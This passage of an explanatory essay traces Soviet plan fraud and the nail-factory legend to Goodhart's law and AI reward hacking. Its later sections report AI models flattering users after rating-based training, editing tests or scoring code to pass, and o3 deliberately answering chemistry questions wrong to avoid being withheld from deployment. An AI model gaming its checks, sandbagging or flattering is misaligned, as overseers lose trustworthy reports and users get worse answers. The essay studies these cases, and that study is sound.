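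Harrison suggests that managers and officials had been copying one another. The economy had grown steadily through the 1950s, so planners were more willing to believe good news and managers were less afraid that a bad year would expose them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparisons with financial bubbles and on studies of crime elsewhere.

Nove's law therefore fails for particular years, but it may hold better over longer periods. Output borrowed from next month comes off next month's total, and investigators were supposed to correct the figures for any fraud they found. Published meat production for 1960 and 1961 was slightly below the 1959 figure, which suggests that officials made at least some corrections. Harrison concludes that fraud probably had little effect on long-run growth rates but could have distorted the figures for individual years by unknown amounts.

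German troops captured a secret copy of the 1941 Soviet economic plan, and after the war Western scholars found that its figures were virtually identical to those the head of Gosplan had announced in public. Berliner took this as evidence that Soviet officials planned with the same statistics they published, rather than keeping a truer set for themselves. If he was right, then when a factory's false report went undetected, the planners were relying on it too.

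### Why superiors went along

Local officials' careers also depended on good figures, so managers who lied often protected their superiors too. Local officials and ministry staff made up about a fifth of the accused in the party investigations but about 6 percent in the trials, which suggests that superiors were much less likely to end up in court than the managers they had helped.

Stalin knew he could not rely on people in the line of command to report honestly. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison 2005) explains that Stalin set up separate agencies for planning, auditing and legal control, which reported to him independently. But the control commission, one of these independent checks, was lenient too. Four out of five proven cases of fraud ended in a transfer or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case out of seven, and the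 penalties were not measurably related to the size of the fraud.

Experienced managers were scarce, and their superiors often could not tell whether a manager had broken the rules for personal gain or to get the job done. The plan could also be mistaken, and accepting a false report was sometimes easier for everyone than having the leadership admit that it had ordered something impossible.

A simple model in Harrison's 2005 paper helps show why this leniency mattered. An agent who obeys earns a wage *w* in every period. An agent who shirks earns *w* plus a gain *e* in one period, then loses the job and all future wages. If the agent values each period's income at a fraction δ of the previous period's, obeying is worth *w*/(1 − δ) and shirking is worth *w* + *e*. With a wage of 100, a gain of 30 and δ of 0.9, obeying is worth 1,000 and shirking only 130.

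The result changes if expulsion is unlikely. With the same numbers, an agent who cheats every period until he is expelled does better than an honest one if the chance of expulsion is below one in thirty per period. If only a fifth of those caught lose their position, roughly as in the party cases, investigators would have to catch at least one in six cheats each period for honesty to be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they show how a severe penalty can fail to deter cheating when most offenders are forgiven.

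People who reported fraud could expect retaliation from the colleagues and bosses they had accused. The government had little success in changing this by law. In 1947 it criminalized withholding information about the theft of state property, and the historian James Heinzen takes this law as a sign of how reluctant people were to inform.

### Did breaking the rules serve the plan?

Some scholars thought the leadership had to tolerate rule-breaking because the system depended on it. According to Bazelon (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron claimed that managers had to disobey to fulfil the plan, although the dictatorship could not admit it. Gerschenkron thought the central authorities knew too little about the factories to enforce their will, and managers had room to act on their own because they knew more.

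This is convincing for much of what Berliner described. When a glavk changed a factory's targets in the middle of a quarter and the steel came late, a director who obeyed every rule about stocks and barter could easily have ended up with idle machines. Illegal trades and hidden reserves let such factories produce real goods. Harrison likewise writes that both honest and dishonest managers had to know which rules to break. But hoarding also made shortages worse elsewhere, so it may not have increased the country's total output.

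The claim fits false reports less well. The tank factory's fraud at least gave it time to finish its tanks. The Zhitomir receipts produced no potatoes, and the Krasnyi Kholm carousel used up cash and travel to move butter from the shops back to the state. Some managers also lied to hide theft or incompetence. Harrison and Kim make the related point in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* that the effect of corruption on Soviet economic performance depended on how people used the proceeds.

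Harrison offers one defence of lying, based on the Riazan affair. Khrushchev's meat target was impossible, and Larionov could have come closer to it honestly only by slaughtering even more animals, which would have left less meat for later years. On this argument, the false reports did less harm than trying harder to obey would have. They also hid the failure for a time from the people who could have lowered the target.

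## The nail factory story and its use in arguments about AI

The best-known story about Soviet planning concerns a nail factory, though there is no good evidence that it happened. In the story, planners in Moscow set the factory a target for the number of nails, so it makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they change the target to weight, it makes a few enormous nails instead. The factory reports its output truthfully both times, so this would be a case of what Berliner called simulation. Writers on AI often use the story to explain how a system can score well and still fail at its job.

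### Tracing the nails

The giant nail appeared in a cartoon in *Krokodil*. In *Must strike with laughter*, Chervyakov describes *Krokodil* as the country's largest satirical magazine and a vital part of the propaganda machine. In the cartoon, a worker asks who needs such a nail. The manager replies that this is a trifle, and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan in one go. Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, date the cartoon to 1954 and give an issue and page number, while others have dated it to about 1960.

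*Newsweek* told a fuller version in 1957. A manager at "Kubishev", presumably the Volga city of Kuibyshev, beat a target for the number of nails by making only small ones. When builders ran short of large nails, planners changed the target to weight, and the manager made only large ones. The factory had never made medium nails, because neither target favoured them.

If the cartoon dates from 1954, *Newsweek* may have picked up a Soviet joke and reported it as news. If it dates from 1960, the cartoonist may have been illustrating a story already going around. The 1954 date is more believable because it comes with a page reference. But the cartoon shows only the giant nail, so the small nails and the change of target must have come from elsewhere.

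Neither source establishes that the factory existed. The *Newsweek* passage doesn't name the manager, date the events or cite a Soviet document. *Krokodil* regularly attacked managers. Klinova and Trofimov (2017), in *Constructing a Negative Image of the "Manager" in the Pages of Krokodil*, found that between 1953 and 1964 the magazine focused most on practices that harmed the state, such as mismanagement and bureaucracy. A cartoonist there could have exaggerated a real case or made one up to illustrate a familiar complaint.

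People also added details to the story as they retold it. The economist Paul Craig Roberts recalled in a memoir that the manager in the cartoon was receiving the Order of Lenin, an award the caption does not mention. Time's *Russia* (1964) presented the nails as a hypothetical and added a third stage, in which a target in rubles would give Russia its first "Solid Gold Nail Factory". Decades later, a commenter on an internet forum told the joke with the gold-nail factory already in operation. None of these versions traces back to Berliner's book, so there is no basis for crediting him with the story.

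### Steel, glass and chandeliers

There is better evidence that units of measurement distorted what Soviet factories made. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, Nove says that mills made steel sheet too heavy because their plans were in tons and orders for thin sheet put the target at risk. In a later book, *The Soviet Economic System*, he adds that sheet glass was too heavy and paper too thick for a similar reason.

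A square metre of steel sheet one millimetre thick weighs about 7.85 kilograms. A mill with a target of 1,000 tons can meet it with about 127,000 square metres of that sheet, or with about 64,000 square metres of sheet twice as thick. If the mill makes the thicker sheet, customers who needed thin sheet get half the area, and each square metre weighs twice as much.

Nove also describes trucks making useless journeys to fulfil plans in ton-kilometres. In 1959 *Pravda* reported Khrushchev's complaints about heavy chandeliers, which factories made because their plans were in tons, and oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to fulfil a plan in rubles. Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal", and they do not show how much material the country wasted. Still, a complaint by the Soviet leader in the Party's newspaper is much stronger evidence than a cartoon.

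Measuring output by weight could also discourage better designs. A factory in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided switching to superior models because they were lighter. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange found this case in *Planning Problems in the USSR*. Another contributor cites a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes, instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could get more pairs from its allotted leather.

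Planners could not solve the problem just by finding a better unit. A target in square metres would have encouraged steel that was too thin. A target in rubles put different products on one scale, but it was only as good as the prices, which, judging by the sofas, were not very good. Sometimes planners set a target for something nobody should have wanted more of. In 1963, Time reported, workers at the Moscow Cable Factory cut its copper use by 260 tons. The plan required the factory to supply 590 tons more scrap metal than it could deliver without making scrap on purpose, and it had to pay a $102,000 fine for the shortfall.

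### Goodhart's law

The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern provided the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

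Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four ways this can happen:

- In the *regressional* form, the measure is only loosely related to the goal, so the top scorers are disappointing. A basketball coach who picks players purely by height will get a worse team than the general link between height and ability suggests.
- In the *causal* form, the measure and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
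- In the *extremal* form, the link holds over the usual range and breaks down beyond it.
- In the *adversarial* form, someone deliberately manipulates the measure.

Thick steel sheet fits the causal form. A mill's tonnage usually rises because it has rolled more sheet, but the mill can also raise it by making each sheet heavier, which does not give customers more sheet. The giant nail is an extremal case, since weight is a reasonable guide to output only while factories make nails of ordinary sizes. Pripiski, or invented output, are adversarial. The distinction matters in practice because planners could use statistics to allow for a factory's good luck, but not for a manager's invented figures.

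The harm a flawed measure does depends partly on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measure becomes less useful only very slowly as people select harder for high scores. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and pushing the score further can make the true result worse. In such cases, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent may not be justified even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99.

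Most of these results assume that the errors are independent of the goal. Soviet managers could create errors by choosing which product to make, so even if tonnage had correlated strongly with usefulness before the target existed, planners could have inferred little from that about what would happen afterwards.

Pursuing a proxy does not always leave people worse off. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two valuable things, *x* and *y*, where total value is *x* + *y* and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neth uses happiness and beauty, but *x* and *y* could also be the quantity and quality of a factory's goods. A factory that maximises quantity alone ends up with about 4.25 of *x* and none of *y*. That is a loss if it started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. Balancing the two would have produced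 about 6.6. A poor country could therefore gain from crude output targets for a while, even if its factories neglected everything the targets left out.

### From nails to AI

*The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, a post from about 2010 on the forum LessWrong, presents the nail factories as the most famous examples of the law and treats them as real. In its explanation, a superior wants a goal that is hard to define and sets a simpler target that has usually accompanied it. Most subordinates then pursue the target, and those who ignore the original goal do better than those who try to pursue both.

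AI developers are in a similar position to the superior. They cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to raise a score, such as a prediction of which answers people will prefer. *Specification gaming*, which many researchers call *reward hacking*, is when an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intention behind it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write that it happens when training pushes a model towards outputs that raise the score but make the result worse by the standard the developers really care about.

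OpenAI described a clear case in May 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thought the extra signal had helped weaken another signal that had been limiting flattery.

Some writers stretch the term much further. *Reward Hacking at the 1937 World's Fair*, a 2026 post, reports that people often consider the Soviets "history's greatest reward hackers" and counts their grand pavilion at the Paris fair as an example. Commenters objected that it was unclear what the reward was or who was pursuing it. They contrasted the pavilion with *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which an AI system got a very high score by going in circles. The objection is a good one, because a steel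 mill that made thick sheet had a known target and clearly met it without serving its purpose, while it is hard to identify anything similar for a pavilion.

### Comparing the practices

Simulation is the closest match to specification gaming. The mill correctly reported the weight of its thick steel, and ChatGPT users did click the thumbs-up. Both numbers were accurate, but the mill raised its number, and the model learned to raise its own, by doing something other than what the numbers were meant to encourage.

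Pripiski, or reports of invented output, resemble cases in which an AI system falsely reports success or tampers with the measure itself. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests and interfering with logs separately from exploiting a score's biases. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had sometimes altered tests or scoring code to get high scores on programming tasks. One difference is that a Soviet manager who invented output usually needed the buyer to keep quiet, while a model that can edit its own test can do so without anyone's cooperation.

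The safety factor differs from proxy optimization because a director who understated capacity was making the measure look worse. The AI counterpart is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, described giving OpenAI's o3 model chemistry questions in a setting where it could learn from documents that a model would not be deployed if it scored too well. In at least one run, o3 reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose.

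The director and the model both responded to what would happen after a good result, as with the ratchet. Even if planners had measured output perfectly, directors would still have had a reason to hold back. The chemistry test was artificial, so it shows that a model can behave this way but not how often models do so in ordinary use. The rest of the safety factor, the hidden steel and spare workers, has no obvious counterpart in a model that answers a question and stops.

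### Do motives matter?

The bonus worked on a Soviet director because he wanted money and a quiet life before anyone gave him a target. Training changes the model itself rather than appealing to existing wants. It makes behaviour that scored well more likely, which shapes whatever dispositions the model ends up with.

That difference affects what happens when the measure changes. If planners had stopped counting steel in tons, directors would have lost their reason for making it too thick, but a model may keep a habit from training even when nobody is scoring it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to more serious misbehaviour, including deception, and that some of this misbehaviour persists through later safety training.

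Directors also feared punishment, which helps explain why they preferred simulation to inventing figures. A penalty changes a model's behaviour only if evaluators catch the behaviour during training, or if the model takes future consequences into account, as o3 seems to have done in the chemistry test.

Another objection is that directors knew what the planners wanted, while an AI system may have only its score to go on. This is true of the system that steered the boat in *CoastRunners*, but much less true of recent language models, which are more like the directors in this respect. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its tricks was consistent with what the user intended, it answered no every time.

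The main reply to all these objections is that the comparison does not depend on motives. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In the AI version, a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the score covers only some of them. Let *w* be the true importance of an aspect, *r* its weight in the score, and λ the degree to which the score drives the system's behaviour, between 0 and 1. The system then acts as if the aspects had these weights:

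- for an aspect that the score covers, λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
- for an aspect that it leaves out, (1 − λ)*w*

An aspect that the score leaves out therefore always loses weight relative to the others. Wang and Huang prove that the overall result is worse than the best possible one whenever λ is above zero and the score leaves something out. They assume only that the system behaves as if it were maximising these weights, not that it wants a high score. Evaluators can estimate λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

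The loss can vary widely. Suppose a factory has 100 units of effort to divide between the number of nails it makes and their usefulness. Both matter equally, but the score covers only the number, at its true weight. If each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is 50 units on each.

| λ | Effort on number | Effort on usefulness | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 0.1 percent |
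| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5 percent |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23 percent |

So we can predict from the shared structure that both factories and AI systems will neglect what nobody measures, but not that the neglect will be serious. That depends on λ and on how much the unmeasured aspects matter. Motives are relevant again here because a director's interests and a model's training help determine λ.

Wang and Huang also respond to the suggestion that evaluators could judge a system's work as a whole and give it one overall score, arguing that a single number controls only one aspect of quality. This argument is less convincing, because in their own model a single number that weighted every aspect properly would cause no distortion. Getting the weights right is hard, as Soviet planners found when they set targets in rubles.

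AI developers have one advantage over Soviet planners. Before they release a model, they can often inspect the program that produces the score and calculate which aspects of the model's output it overvalues. Planners could not work out in advance every way that a thousand directors would meet a target set in tons.

Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that a sufficiently capable system would put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate, rather than only neglecting what evaluators miss. The Soviet record offers only a loose parallel. Managers who falsified reports were mostly covering up large shortfalls, which suggests they cheated because they were failing rather than because they had become unusually capable.

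### Was gaming the main Soviet problem?

In his Slate Star Codex review of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's semi-fictional book about Soviet planning, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that factories gamed their targets but writes that this "wasn't the crux of the problem". He saw the main problem as allocation, or getting materials and equipment to the people who could use them. By contrast, people who use the Soviet Union as a warning about AI often imply that gaming ruined its economy.

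In one of the book's stories, a Siberian pig farmer needs wood for sties so that his pigs will not freeze. The planners have not allocated him any, while a nearby factory is about to burn wood it does not need. The farmer buys the wood illegally and is sentenced to years of hard labour. Nobody in the story is gaming a measure.

Another story connects the two problems. A tyre factory has a target of 150,000 tyres a year but a machine that can make only 100,000. The managers wreck the machine, hoping to get a new model that can make 150,000. But the manufacturer, whose own plan is measured in kilograms, has cancelled the new model because it weighs less than the old one, so the tyre factory gets another machine like the one it wrecked. Planners had set an impossible target, and a bad measure then kept them from supplying the equipment needed to meet it.

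Alexander was not sure how many of these stories were true, so they are weak evidence about which problem did more damage. Other sources support his view, though. Time reported that logs from the Urals were going to Siberian mills while Siberian logs went to mills in the Urals, and that more than $3 billion worth of usable equipment was waiting for installation. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), which summarizes work by Nove and the political scientist Peter Rutland, describes how planners could not trace all the effects of a single change. Even honest directors would have had idle machines if the planners had sent their steel to the wrong place.

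But honest reporting would have made allocation easier. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. Planners could have used it to decide where to send steel, but only if they knew how much each factory already had and how much it could make, and directors had good reasons to hide both. It is therefore hard to say how much of the Soviet economy's poor performance came from gaming, so its failure is weak evidence of how much damage AI systems would do by gaming their scores.
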